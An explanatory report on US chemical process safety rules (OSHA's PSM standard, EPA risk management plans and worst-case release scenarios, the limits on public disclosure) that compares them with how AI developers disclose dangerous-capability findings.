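# Chemical Hazard Analyses, Risk Management Plans and Restricted Disclosure, and What They Imply for Dangerous AI Capability Findings

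## Chemical accidents and the three audiences for hazard information

Facilities in the United States that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals must analyze possible accidents in writing, follow written operating procedures, and file a plan with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The plan includes a worst-case release scenario, a prescribed calculation of how far harm would reach if the largest quantity in one vessel or pipe escaped. In 1990 Congress required that these plans be available to the public. In 1999 it limited how officials may release the worst-case scenarios, after the Federal Bureau of Investigation and other agencies warned that anyone in the world could search them online for a target. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models now face a comparable decision about what to disclose when their tests show that a model could help someone do serious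 harm.

### Bhopal and the American response

In 1984 a release of methyl isocyanate, a toxic chemical used to make pesticides, killed more than 2,000 people at Bhopal, India. That figure comes from *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), the rule that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department's workplace-safety agency, eventually issued in response. *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements; Risk Management Programs Under the Clean Air Act* (2000), by EPA and the Department of Justice, put the dead in the thousands and the injured in the hundreds of thousands, and traced most federal work on chemical accidents to the disaster.

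American companies also made and used methyl isocyanate, so OSHA investigated them. It found that its standards for toxic substances dealt mainly with routine, daily exposure, while its standards for flammable liquids and compressed gases concentrated on equipment. None dealt specifically with the hazards of a chemical process or with protecting employees from a large release. OSHA had to address those dangers through the general duty clause, a catch-all provision of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, and support its citations with industry's own standards.

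In August 1985 a plant in Institute, West Virginia, released aldicarb oxime and a second chemical, injuring 135 people but killing nobody. OSHA then ran a trial programme of special inspections at a few chemical plants and concluded that inspectors had to examine a plant's management as well as the physical condition of its equipment. The programme's final report recommended standards for the overall management of chemical production and handling. It opposed rules that specify equipment in detail, because such rules "tend to freeze technology".

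That recommendation largely explains why so much written hazard information exists. When a rule requires a company to analyse its own process, instead of installing a prescribed type of valve, the company produces documents describing how the process could fail, and somebody then has to decide who may read them.

A separate line of law covered people living near chemical facilities. In 1985 EPA began a programme encouraging communities to plan for chemical emergencies, and in 1986 Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. The Act provided for local emergency planning committees, which prepare a community's plan for a chemical emergency, and for state commissions. It also required EPA to list extremely hazardous substances and the quantity of each that would trigger planning. The Congressional Research Service's *EPA's Role in Emergency Planning and Notification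 at Chemical Facilities* describes the planning requirements as a way to give communities and first responders the information they need about local chemical hazards. A fire department could use this information to prepare for a release, but preventing releases was a different task, and accidents continued. In October 1989 an accident at the Phillips 66 chemical complex in Houston killed 24 people and injured 132, and in July 1990 another at an Arco Chemical plant killed 17.

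### Two mandates in one statute

OSHA proposed a workplace standard on 17 July 1990. The Clean Air Act Amendments, which became law on 15 November, required OSHA to issue such a standard and gave EPA a parallel duty.

U.S. Congress' *Section 304 of the Clean Air Act Amendments* (1990) directed the Secretary of Labor to issue a chemical process safety standard within 12 months, in coordination with EPA. The standard had to protect "employees" from accidental releases "in the workplace", and the section refers to both repeatedly. Congress listed 14 minimum elements for the standard, including a written hazard assessment and written operating procedures. OSHA published its process safety management (PSM) standard on 24 February 1992, a little over three months late.

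Section 112(r) of the Clean Air Act places a general duty on facilities that handle extremely hazardous chemicals to do so safely. It also directed EPA to write accident-prevention rules for the facilities that pose the greatest risk. Each of those facilities had to send EPA a plan describing its hazards and precautions, including the possible effects of a worst-case release on the public and the environment. Congress set a deadline of 15 November 1993 for the rules, which EPA missed by much more than OSHA missed its own. According to EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), the agency published its list of chemicals in January 1994 and the main rule on 20 June 1996.

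The Risk Management Program is EPA's set of accident-prevention rules, and a risk management plan is the document a facility files under them. The first plans were due on 21 June 1999, and facilities must revise and resubmit them every five years, according to the archived *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions Overview*. By April 2000 about 15,000 facilities had filed.

The two mandates also give different people access to the results. Under section 304, employers must consult employees and their representatives on the hazard assessment and give them access to it and to the other required records. The section gives people living nearby no right of access. Section 112(r) requires the risk management plans to be available to the public. Congress therefore created both internal and public hazard information in the same statute, and the later dispute concerned only the public information.

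### Inside and outside the fence

OSHA protects workers inside the plant's fence, and EPA protects the people and the environment outside it. OSHA's *Process Safety Management and Risk Management Plan Regulatory Requirements* attributes this division to Congress and describes the two rules as complementary. The division is not strict, because EPA also counts workers among the people its rules should protect. OSHA exempted certain "remote" processes where no employees are present, but EPA considered that exemption wrong for its own purposes because such a process may still be near homes or a park.

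Many facilities fall under both rules. Congress foresaw this overlap and required EPA to coordinate its requirements with OSHA's. A Senate committee reasoned in its report that two agencies pursuing the same purpose should not impose duplicate or unduly burdensome requirements. EPA therefore adopted OSHA's standard as the prevention programme for certain facilities subject to both rules. EPA (2013) explained in a fact sheet that one programme can protect workers, the public and the environment together. In addition to OSHA's standard, EPA's rules require facilities to estimate off-site consequences, coordinate with local emergency responders, and file the plan.

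OSHA and EPA each have a list of regulated chemicals, with a threshold quantity for each one. OSHA's standard applies to a process with at least the threshold quantity of a listed chemical, while EPA's rules apply only to a process with more than that amount. A process that meets an agency's test is called a covered process. Storage can count as a process, as well as manufacture.

The lists also differ. Section 304 called for toxic, flammable, highly reactive and explosive substances, whereas EPA's list has only toxic and flammable ones. Because the test applies to each process rather than the whole site, a facility may run a covered process next to one that neither rule covers. The test also brings in businesses that few people would call chemical plants. Besides chemical manufacturing and petroleum refining, the sectors EPA names as potentially affected include food manufacturing, utilities,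 warehousing and farm chemical distribution.

How closely the two rules should match is again in dispute. EPA added requirements on prevention, emergency response and public information in 2017, though most never took effect. It rescinded or modified some of them in 2019 and restored many in 2024, according to EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026). In February 2026, the agency proposed to withdraw or change much of the 2024 rule. It said the changes would remove duplicate requirements and align the rule more closely with OSHA's standard, and that it lacked specific data showing that the current requirements reduce accidents. EPA estimates that the proposal would save about $235–240 million a year, mostly by dropping requirements on safer technology.

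Opponents of the proposal point to the accidents. *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, published in September 2026 by Earthjustice, an environmental law organisation campaigning against the proposal, totals the harm from incidents that industry has reported since 2004 at facilities under EPA's rules. It counts 113 deaths, 20,150 people who were injured, went to hospital or sought immediate medical care, and 764,019 who had to evacuate or shelter in place. These totals show that accidents continue and affect people well beyond the workforce, but not how many accidents the 2024 requirements would prevent, a question on which EPA says it lacks data.

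The case for alignment is strongest where both agencies require the same precaution for the same equipment. It is weaker for duties concerning the neighbours, because OSHA had no mandate to impose them. The proposal was still pending in late September. In a client note of 7 August, *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule before the end of the year.

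### Who reads what

These laws give three audiences different access to chemical hazard information. People inside the plant work from the written operating procedures and the process hazard analysis, a written study of what could go wrong in a process. Government officials receive the full risk management plan, including its worst-case release scenarios. The public can read the plan's executive summary but has only restricted access to the sections that contain the scenarios.

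The restriction comes from the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act of 1999 (the 1999 Act). The Act defines officials broadly, including members of local emergency planning committees and contractors working for federal, state or local government. A committee member may therefore read a nearby plant's worst-case scenario for official purposes, but generally may not give a neighbour a copy.

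Hazard information is hardest to share with the public because it can't be published to only some people. A family living near a chlorine tank has good reason to want to know how far a gas cloud might travel and how many people live within that distance, but someone looking for a tank to attack would want the same information. Sharing it with employees and officials is easier because an employer or agency knows who they are and can attach conditions to what they receive.

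AI developers have begun to produce hazard information of their own. A dangerous-capability finding is a test result or judgement that an AI model could materially help cause severe harm, for example through cyberattack or biological weapons. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published one in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), which named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cyber capability, a step above "High" on its own scale. Publishing such a finding can help the owners of vulnerable computer systems prepare and let outsiders judge whether the developer's precautions are adequate. Publishing the details behind it, such as which attacks succeeded and how, could also help an attacker. The developer's staff, government officials and the public may each have a reasonable claim to know about the danger, but not an equal claim to every detail. Congress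 faced the same problem with the worst-case scenarios for chemical accidents.

### Timeline

- 1984: chemical release at Bhopal, India
- 1986: Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act
- 15 November 1990: Clean Air Act Amendments
- 24 February 1992: OSHA's PSM standard
- 20 June 1996: EPA's Risk Management Program rule
- 1999: the 1999 Act
- 11 March 2024: EPA's Safer Communities by Chemical Accident Prevention rule
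- 24 February 2026: EPA's proposed revision of the 2024 rule

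## The written hazard analyses and operating procedures OSHA requires

OSHA's process safety management (PSM) standard is section 1910.119 of Title 29 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of the Code, gives the text in force on 13 August 2026 under the title *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*. Its requirements for hazard analyses and operating procedures match those OSHA explained when it issued the rule in 1992, but the wording on which flammable liquids and gases bring a process under the standard has changed. EPA's proposal of February 2026 concerns EPA's own matching rules and would not change OSHA's standard.

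The employer's duties fall under 14 headings:

- Employee participation: consult workers and give them access to the documents
- Process safety information: compile data on the chemicals, technology and equipment
- Process hazard analysis: study what could go wrong
- Operating procedures: write instructions for running the process safely
- Training: train operators before they start and at least every three years afterwards
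- Contractors: check their safety record and explain the hazards to them
- Pre-startup safety review: check a new or significantly modified facility before chemicals enter it
- Mechanical integrity: inspect, test and repair vessels, pipes, valves and alarms
- Hot work permits: control welding and other work that makes sparks
- Management of change: review any change other than a like-for-like replacement before making it
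- Incident investigation: begin within 48 hours of a catastrophic release or a near miss
- Emergency planning: prepare an action plan for the whole plant
- Compliance audits: check compliance at least every three years
- Trade secrets: give the people doing this work the information they need, even if it is secret

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews regulations, suggested that a firm might use its hazard analysis to decide which of the other requirements it needed to meet. OSHA replied that Congress had set the standard's minimum elements. It also agreed with industry witnesses that the elements depend on one another, so a weakness in one could cause an accident even if the others were sound.

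### Process hazard analysis

Before the analysis begins, the employer must compile written information about the process's chemicals, technology and equipment. The chemical information includes toxicity, reactivity and the effects of mixing chemicals by mistake. The technology information includes the largest quantity the plant intends to hold and the safe upper and lower limits for conditions such as temperature, pressure and flow. The equipment information includes construction materials, relief systems, and diagrams of the piping and instruments. If the original technical information for an old process no longer exists, the employer may develop it alongside the analysis.

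The employer then chooses a method suited to the complexity of the process. The standard names six:

- What-if: the team asks what would happen if, say, a pump stopped or an operator opened the wrong valve.
- Checklist: the team compares the plant with a prepared list of known hazards.
- What-if/checklist: the team combines the two.
- Hazard and operability study: the team takes each section of the process in turn and asks what would follow if flow, pressure or another condition departed from its intended value.
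- Failure mode and effects analysis: the team works forward from the ways each component can fail.
- Fault tree analysis: the team starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could produce it.

Each method can miss things. OSHA warns in non-binding guidance, printed with the standard in eCFR, that a checklist works well for a stable process but may overlook the most recent changes. OSHA originally proposed to accept only these six methods. Many companies, including Exxon and Johnson Wax, objected that a closed list would freeze the methods at their current state. OSHA's own inspection programme had made a similar argument against detailed equipment rules. OSHA agreed with the companies, and an employer may now use any appropriate equivalent method.

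Whatever the method, the analysis must address seven subjects:

- the hazards of the process
- any previous incident that was likely to have had catastrophic consequences in the workplace
- the engineering and administrative controls, such as alarms and work rules
- the consequences if those controls fail
- facility siting, which includes where people and buildings stand in relation to the process
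- human factors, such as the ways an operator could make a mistake
- a qualitative evaluation of the range of possible effects on employees

OSHA used the word "qualitative" to settle a dispute over its proposal to require a "consequence analysis". Chevron and Mobil feared that this would mean carrying out elaborate technical studies. Mobil gave the examples of modelling vapour clouds and calculating the probability of an accident, and argued that the results depend on subjective assumptions and are difficult to validate. OSHA agreed that such techniques would add an unnecessary burden and acknowledged that it lacked the data to define a reasonable quantitative analysis. An employer can therefore comply without calculating how far a gas cloud would travel, which EPA requires in its worst-case release scenario. However, the employer's internal analysis has to examine how safeguards might fail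 in more detail than EPA's scenario does.

The analysis must be done by a team with expertise in engineering and process operations. The team must include at least one employee with experience of the particular process and one member who knows the chosen method. A small company may hire consultants, but one of its own employees must still take part. During the rulemaking, some participants wanted OSHA to guarantee an employee representative a place on the team, while many companies argued that employers should choose members for their expertise. OSHA did not guarantee a place, but it did require employers to consult employees and their representatives on how every analysis is developed and conducted.

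Trade associations also objected to OSHA's proposal to make employers implement all of the team's recommendations. The Fertilizer Institute argued that a team must be free to make broad recommendations "at risk of being wrong", because it has no time to research each one completely. The Synthetic Organic and Chemical Manufacturers Association pointed out that companies often find a better solution on further study. OSHA changed "implemented" to "resolved", and an employer may now reject or modify a recommendation if it explains its decision in writing. If it decides to act, it must draw up a written schedule, finish as soon as possible and inform the workers affected. OSHA expected most actions to take one to two years.

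The change was sensible because a team might make fewer recommendations if it knew management had to carry out all of them. But it also lets a company comply by declining a recommendation, and only someone who reads the file can judge whether the company had good reason to decline. In February 2026, EPA proposed changing its own requirement for documenting declined recommendations, among other provisions.

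Employers had until 26 May 1997 to complete their first analyses, with at least a quarter due by May 1994. Industry had asked for five or seven years because too few experienced people were available to lead the studies. At least every five years after the first analysis, a qualified team must update and revalidate it so that it matches the current process. Pennzoil and the American Petroleum Institute supported this interval on the understanding that the team need not start again. OSHA agreed that the team could review the old analysis and the changes since, then decide how much new work to do.

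The employer must keep every analysis and update, along with the documented resolution of each recommendation, for the life of the process. OSHA originally proposed requiring employers to keep only the two most recent analyses. A plant that has run since the 1990s should therefore still have a record of each recommendation its management rejected and the reason for rejecting it.

### Operating procedures

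The operating procedures must give clear instructions for running each covered process safely. They cover initial startup, normal operations, temporary operations, emergency shutdown, emergency operations, normal shutdown, and startup after an emergency shutdown or a turnaround (a planned closure for maintenance). They must also state which conditions require an emergency shutdown and make qualified operators responsible for it.

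The procedures must also give the operating limits, the consequences of deviating from them, and the steps to correct or avoid a deviation. If a reactor must stay below 150°C, for example, the operator needs to know what could happen at 160°C and what to do before it gets that hot. Other required entries cover the chemicals' hazards, precautions against exposure, what to do after contact with a chemical, control of raw materials and stock levels, and the plant's safety systems and their functions.

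OSHA wanted even new or inexperienced employees to respond to an event with a response planned in advance. Under its guidance, startup needs different instructions from normal operation, including how to raise a unit's temperature properly. Where software controls the process, the procedures should explain its logic, which may not otherwise be apparent to the operator. Workers who are not fluent in English need the procedures in a language they understand.

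Employers must keep the procedures readily accessible to the people who operate and maintain the process, and must review them as often as necessary. They must certify every year that the procedures are current and accurate. OSHA added this annual check to the final rule to stop plants relying on outdated instructions. However, the standard does not require an outsider to confirm that the procedures describe what operators actually do.

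### One row of a hazard study

The row below comes from a hazard and operability study of an invented frozen-food warehouse whose refrigeration system holds 14,000 pounds of anhydrous ammonia. OSHA's standard applies because its threshold for that chemical is 10,000 pounds. The team is analysing what could go wrong in the storage tank during a delivery from a road tanker. The operating procedures allow the tank to be filled to at most 85 per cent, because liquid ammonia needs room to expand as it warms.

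| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguards | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tank fills beyond 85 per cent | The level gauge sticks and the operator keeps filling | The liquid expands as it warms, the relief valve opens, and ammonia escapes beside a loading dock where six people work | The operator watches the gauge; a high-level alarm sounds; the relief valve prevents the tank from bursting | Install a separate level switch that closes the filling valve at 85 per cent |

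Some of this is fact that the team can check, such as the 85 per cent limit, the position of the relief valve and the number of people at the dock. The instrument diagram also shows that the alarm takes its reading from the same gauge the operator watches.

Other entries depend on judgement. The team has to decide whether a stuck gauge is likely enough to deserve attention, whether an operator would notice that the reading had stopped changing, and how effective the safeguards would be. The row lists three safeguards, but one faulty gauge would defeat both the operator and the alarm, and the third, the relief valve, protects the tank by releasing ammonia. Another competent team might consider these safeguards adequate and recommend nothing.

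The employer must resolve the team's recommendation, but it need not install the switch. It could instead decide to weigh each delivery and order only what the tank has room for, then record why it considers this sufficient. If it does install the switch, it must review the change beforehand, update the diagram and operating procedures, and train the affected workers before restarting the process.

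An inspection finding can require an employer to act even if no one has recommended a repair. If a gauge is outside its acceptable limits, the employer must repair it before using it again, or repair it in a safe and timely manner while taking other measures to keep the operation safe.

### Who may read the documents

The standard gives employees and their representatives access to hazard analyses and other records, as Congress had required. OSHA added a requirement that employers have a written plan for involving them. The United Steelworkers union wanted workers to take part in the discussion and review the reports, but told OSHA that consultation did not mean a power to veto or change the employer's programme. A separate proposal would have required employers to communicate the technical information to operators. Many companies doubted that so much detail would be useful, and OSHA settled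 for a right to see all of it and training in what each job requires.

The narrower paragraph on contractors requires a plant to tell a contracting company about the known fire, explosion and toxic-release hazards related to its work, and to explain the relevant parts of the emergency plan. The contractor must then instruct its own employees. These duties apply to work such as maintenance, repair and major renovation on or next to a covered process, but not to incidental services such as laundry or catering. If an incident involved a contractor's work, one of the contractor's employees must join the investigation.

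OSHA does not routinely receive these documents, but its inspectors can obtain them when they visit a plant. OSHA considered requiring employers to notify its local office if they had a covered process, but decided that this would duplicate existing reporting under other laws and that it could get plant locations from EPA. The guidance lists insurers and local emergency planners among the possible users of the compiled technical information, but does not require employers to give them anything.

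The Chemical Manufacturers Association worried that if inspectors took documents away, trade secrets in them could become public. OSHA pointed to existing protections. It is a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority, the Occupational Safety and Health Act requires inspectors to keep them confidential, and the Freedom of Information Act exempts them from public release.

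Within the plant, trade secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold information. Employers must give all necessary information, including trade secrets, to the people who compile the technical information, help with the hazard analysis, write the procedures, investigate incidents, plan for emergencies or carry out audits. They may require these people to sign confidentiality agreements. Other employees and their representatives can also obtain trade secrets in the documents, subject to the access procedures in OSHA's Hazard Communication standard, a separate rule on informing workers about chemicals. OSHA did not carry over that rule's clause protecting secret details of processes and mixtures, because workers need some process information. Employers must prove that a claimed trade secret is genuine, and OSHA expected to find relatively few genuine ones.

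The standard's trade secret provisions protect companies from competitors. Under the definition in the eCFR, a trade secret must give the employer an advantage over competitors who lack the information. Knowing that one faulty gauge would defeat two safeguards on the ammonia tank may offer no such advantage but still help an attacker. The standard has no separate category for information that is dangerous to release. Such a category was less necessary here than in EPA's rules, because the standard does not require employers to publish any analysis or procedure.

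### Whether written analysis changes conduct

When it issued the standard, OSHA predicted that it would save many lives. The agency estimated that major accidents involving hazardous materials had killed an average of 330 people a year from 1983 to 1990 and injured or sickened another 1,918, excluding three states that already had their own rules. It forecast a 40 per cent reduction in the first five years and 80 per cent in the next five:

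| Period | Deaths avoided each year | Injuries and illnesses avoided each year |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1–5 | 132 | 767 |
| Years 6–10 | 264 | 1,534 |

These figures are forecasts that assume full compliance. They also depend on OSHA's estimate of 330 deaths, which it made by adjusting its own accident data with the help of consultants' analyses. The four recent American accidents that OSHA listed as major, from October 1989 to May 1991, killed 51 people. Unless the estimate was too high, most of the deaths in it must have come from less prominent accidents.

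OMB called the approach's effectiveness uncertain and suggested that the rule expire after five years unless accidents fell significantly. OSHA answered that the rule would take five years to come fully into effect, so it might expire before anyone could judge it.

To support the 80 per cent figure, OSHA cited data from Air Products and Chemicals suggesting that a comprehensive programme could reduce accidents and injuries by 97.5 per cent. A safety consultant who had worked with 500 companies reported a median improvement of nearly 75 per cent, but this measured the companies' safety programmes rather than deaths or injuries, and applied only to companies committed to a long-term effort. A power-plant project reduced accidents by 56 per cent, and OSHA reasoned that a more comprehensive programme, legally enforced at more dangerous plants, could do about 25 percentage points better. This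 evidence makes some benefit plausible, but results from willing companies are a poor guide to how reluctant ones will respond to a legal requirement.

The benefit may arise because writing an analysis can change how staff work before anybody enforces it. The manager of a small plant wrote that, after the plant adopted a process safety programme, staff began routinely questioning technology more than 35 years old and looking for safer ways to work.

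Investigations of later chemical accidents by the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), an independent federal agency, show how the system can fail. Its reports cannot tell us how many accidents the standard prevented, because it studies only those that happened.

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit that processes hydrocarbons. According to CSB's *BP America (Texas City) Refinery Explosion*, a distillation tower flooded and its pressure rose too high, causing a geyser-like release from a vent stack. The explosions killed 15 workers and injured 180 other people. CSB (2005) reported in its preliminary findings that all the deaths occurred in and around trailers, some as close as 121 feet to the release. The agency concluded that the trailers were too close to the unit.

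The standard already covered the main elements of this accident. It requires hazard analyses to address siting and human factors, and operating procedures to cover startup and the consequences of exceeding operating limits. Every initial analysis had been due almost eight years before the accident. Requiring companies to consider these hazards in writing did not keep the trailers away from the unit or prevent the tower from flooding. CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) lists safety culture, human factors and regulatory oversight among the key issues.

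EHS Today's *CSB* (2007) reported that the investigators found "organizational and safety deficiencies at all levels" of BP, and that they also faulted OSHA for failing to enforce the PSM standard at petrochemical plants such as this one. OSHA had concentrated its inspections on workplaces with high injury rates. Those rates mostly reflect common accidents such as falls, so a plant with a low injury rate can still be close to a major explosion. The hazard analysis may contain better evidence of that danger, but an inspector has to visit the plant and read it.

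On 13 June 2013, a reboiler (a heat exchanger that boils liquid for a distillation column) ruptured at the Williams olefins plant in Geismar, Louisiana, and a cloud of flammable vapour ignited. The reboiler was out of service and isolated but held a liquid propane mixture, according to *CSB Reveals Final Report on La. Chemical Explosion*, and the pressure rose sharply when the mixture was heated. CSB's *Williams Geismar Olefins Plant Reboiler Rupture and Fire* (2016) reports two deaths and 167 reported injuries, and lists process hazard analysis and operating procedures among its key issues.

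CSB (2016) concluded that failings in the plant's process safety management over the previous 12 years had left the reboiler without protection against excessive pressure. CHEManager's *CSB Cites Poor Safety for Williams Explosion* (2016) reported that the company had failed to manage or review significant changes. Two of those changes introduced new hazards to the reboiler. Employers must review such changes before making them, and the revalidation every five years should catch anything they miss. At least two revalidations should have come due in those 12 years.

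About 800 contractors were at Geismar when the reboiler ruptured, compared with a permanent workforce of about 110. The plant's operator had to warn the contractors of known hazards related to their work, but it could not warn them of a danger it had missed in its own reviews.

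## EPA risk management plans and worst-case release scenarios

EPA's Risk Management Program (40 CFR Part 68) goes further than OSHA's standard by requiring a facility to calculate how far a release could reach and send the result to the government.

A facility checks whether any process holds more than the threshold quantity of a listed chemical. For each process that does, it calculates a worst-case release and reviews the past five years for accidents. The results help determine which of three sets of duties applies. The facility then carries out those duties, coordinates with local emergency responders, and files a risk management plan summarising what it has done.

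About 15,000 facilities had filed plans by April 2000. In its February 2026 proposal, EPA counts 12,396 registered facilities in 2014 and 11,510 in 2023, the latest year it gives. A facility that no longer has a covered process must deregister within six months and state its reason. Commenters gave EPA a breakdown of deregistrations as of October 2016, in which 1,998 facilities had stopped using any regulated substance, 1,888 had ceased operating, 1,215 had cut their stocks below the threshold, and 1,470 had left the reason blank. Some of the decline therefore reflects a real reduction in hazard, but a facility that keeps its stock just under the threshold can leave the programme while remaining almost as dangerous as before.

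### Programs 1, 2 and 3

EPA sets the level of duties for each process, so one site may have processes at different levels.

Program 1 has the fewest requirements. A process qualifies if it has had no release with off-site consequences in the past five years and its worst-case release would reach no public receptor. Public receptors are off-site places where a release could expose members of the public, such as homes, schools, hospitals and recreation areas.

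Program 3 has the most requirements. It covers processes that do not qualify for Program 1 and that either fall under OSHA's standard or belong to certain industrial sectors. EPA chose those sectors based on their history of releases between 1987 and 1993.

Program 2 covers the remaining processes, which are often simpler and run by smaller businesses. Their owners must still assess hazards, run a prevention programme and prepare for emergencies. However, Program 2 has no requirements on management of change, pre-startup reviews, contractors or hot work, and EPA added requirements on employee participation only in 2024.

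EPA calls the Program 3 prevention duties "fundamentally identical" to OSHA's standard. In 1996 it copied OSHA's paragraph on employee participation, changing only "employer" to "owner or operator". It also told commenters that a facility complying with OSHA's standard would comply with the Program 3 prevention requirements. EPA's 2024 rule introduced some differences. For example, OSHA requires a plant to keep a hot work permit only until the work is finished, while the 2024 rule requires the plant to keep it for three more years.

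The invented frozen-food warehouse would fall under Program 3. Its 14,000 pounds of anhydrous ammonia exceed EPA's 10,000-pound threshold, OSHA's standard covers its refrigeration system, and people live close enough for a worst-case release to reach them. The warehouse could use one hazard analysis and one set of operating procedures to meet both agencies' prevention rules.

### What the facility files and what it keeps

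The full hazard analysis, operating procedures, training records and audit reports stay at the plant. The plan that goes to EPA has an executive summary in prose, which includes a brief description of the possible off-site consequences, and nine sections of data:

| Section | Contents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Registration: the facility, its chemicals and its program levels |
| 2 | Worst-case releases of toxic chemicals |
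| 3 | Alternative releases of toxic chemicals |
| 4 | Worst-case releases of flammable chemicals |
| 5 | Alternative releases of flammable chemicals |
| 6 | Accidents in the past five years |
| 7 | Prevention programme for Program 3 processes |
| 8 | Prevention programme for Program 2 processes |
| 9 | Emergency response |

Sections 2 to 5 make up the off-site consequence analysis (OCA), the part that the 1999 Act restricts.

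Most answers in the nine sections are numbers, ticked boxes, or yes or no. EPA and the Department of Justice noted in 2000 that this format makes the data easy to compile electronically but generally prevents facilities from submitting detailed information. A Program 3 facility, for instance, gives the date it last reviewed its process safety information but does not list the engineering codes it follows, which can number in the hundreds at a complex site.

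The warehouse's plan would leave out much of what its hazard study found. Section 7 has boxes for the kind of monitoring equipment in use, such as detectors near the process or around the perimeter, but it would not show that the tank's high-level alarm depends on the same gauge the operator watches. An official would have to read the hazard study or the instrument diagram to find that weakness.

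Facilities had always documented how they resolved their hazard-analysis recommendations, but before the 2024 rule they did not have to send those documents to EPA. The rule requires Program 3 plans to include the reasons for declining recommendations on natural hazards, power loss, facility siting, and gaps between the engineering standards used to build a process and the current ones. EPA now proposes to drop this requirement, arguing that plants already have the information on file and that a team might avoid recording an idea as a recommendation if declining it means explaining why to the government.

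Trade associations made a similar argument in the 1990s, when they persuaded OSHA not to require employers to implement every recommendation. The concern is reasonable, but without the requirement EPA could judge a refusal only by obtaining the plant's own records. EPA has asked for comments on keeping the requirement and on how it might use the explanations to identify problems.

### Worst-case and alternative scenarios

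When a facility calculates the largest quantity that could escape in a worst-case release scenario, it may account for administrative controls, such as a written rule against filling a tank completely. It may also account for passive mitigation, which is equipment that limits a release without human action, machinery or a supply of energy. Common examples are dikes and berms, the walls and banks that contain a spill.

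The worst-case scenario must assume that all active mitigation has failed. Active mitigation is any safeguard that needs a person, a machine or a power supply to work, such as a water spray that absorbs escaping gas or a valve that closes automatically when a sensor detects a leak.

An alternative release scenario is more likely to happen than the worst case. The owner chooses suitable conditions for it and may count both passive and active mitigation. The warehouse owner could use the accident from the hazard study, in which an overfilled tank warms up and its relief valve releases ammonia beside the loading dock. A local fire department might find this scenario more useful for planning because the department is more likely to face it.

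Both kinds of scenario are used to calculate the distance to an endpoint, the level of exposure at which the calculation stops. For a toxic chemical, the endpoint is a concentration in air set by EPA. For a flammable chemical, it may be the pressure from an explosion or the heat from a fire. The worst-case scenario for a flammable chemical assumes that it forms a vapour cloud and explodes, and the endpoint is a blast pressure of one pound per square inch above normal.

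The plan then gives the number of residents within that distance and identifies the kinds of public receptors there. It also identifies environmental receptors, such as national or state parks. Attaching a map is optional.

### A worked calculation

The warehouse's worst-case calculation has six steps:

1. Quantity. The storage tank is the largest vessel. At the 85 per cent limit in the operating procedures it holds 12,000 pounds of ammonia, and the other 2,000 pounds are in pipes and smaller vessels. Because the limit is an administrative control, the warehouse may use 12,000 pounds.
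2. Release rate. Part 68 requires the facility to assume that a toxic gas stored as a liquid under pressure all escapes in ten minutes. The rate is 12,000 ÷ 10 = 1,200 pounds a minute.
3. Weather. The wind blows at 1.5 metres a second, or about 3.4 miles an hour, and the air is in stability class F, the most stable. Air this calm mixes little, so the gas stays concentrated as it drifts. A facility may use other values if it has data to support them.
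4. Endpoint. For ammonia, EPA uses 0.14 milligrams per litre of air, or about 200 parts per million. Nearly everyone could breathe that concentration for up to an hour without serious or irreversible harm.
5. Distance. A facility can use EPA's lookup tables, its RMP*Comp software or another suitable model. At 1,200 pounds a minute, the ammonia table gives about 2 miles in open country and between 1 and 1.5 miles in a built-up area. The warehouse is in open country, so it reports 2 miles.
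6. Population. A circle with a radius of 2 miles has an area of π × 2², or about 12.6 square miles. If an average of 700 people live in each square mile, the plan reports about 8,800 residents.

The figure of 8,800 includes everyone living inside the circle, but a cloud would drift with the wind. If it spread across a 30-degree wedge, a twelfth of the circle, about 730 of those residents would be in its path. Fewer still might be hurt, because some would be away from home and others would have closed their windows or left before the gas arrived.

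The calculation also does not estimate how likely the release is. The scenario sections of the plan have no entry for probability, and the calculation does not depend on how well the plant is run. A warehouse that inspects its tank every month would report the same distance as one that has neglected its tank for years, if the tanks and surroundings were alike. This makes the results easier to compare and leaves owners less room to choose favourable assumptions. But a reader who wants to know which warehouse is more likely to have an accident needs other evidence, such as the accident history or an inspection report.

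A real release could be larger than the result, which is intended as a worst case. The calculation assumes that only one vessel fails, but an explosion or earthquake might damage several. It also assumes that operators keep to the 85 per cent limit, although the warehouse's hazard study describes how a faulty gauge could lead an operator to exceed it.

The rules on mitigation also affect which improvements change the worst-case result. If the warehouse installed the automatic filling valve its team recommended, an overfilled tank would become less likely, but the worst-case distance would stay at 2 miles. Storing half as much ammonia would reduce the distance to about 1.4 miles, because at this scale the distance grows roughly with the square root of the release rate. The area of the circle and the number of residents inside it would fall by about half.

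Two miles is well within the usual range. According to EPA, 90 per cent of toxic worst-case distances are six miles or less. EPA used that figure in 2024 to decide who could request information from a facility. A six-mile circle covers about 113 square miles, nine times the area of the two-mile circle around the warehouse.

### Safer technology and third-party audits

The worst-case calculation has been a fixed part of the programme, but EPA has repeatedly changed its position on two prevention duties. One is a safer-technology and alternatives analysis, in which a facility looks for less hazardous ways to run its process. The other is a third-party audit, in which an independent auditor leads the check on whether the facility complies with the rules.

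| Year | Safer-technology analysis | Third-party audit |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | EPA requires it for Program 3 processes in paper, petroleum and chemical manufacturing | EPA requires it after one reportable accident |
| 2019 | EPA removes the requirement | EPA removes the requirement |
| 2024 | EPA requires it for Program 3 processes in petroleum and chemical manufacturing, and some facilities must also adopt a safer measure | EPA requires it after one reportable accident, or where conditions at a facility could lead to one |
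| 2026 (proposed) | EPA would require it only for new Program 3 processes, in any sector | EPA would either remove the requirement or apply it after two accidents in five years |

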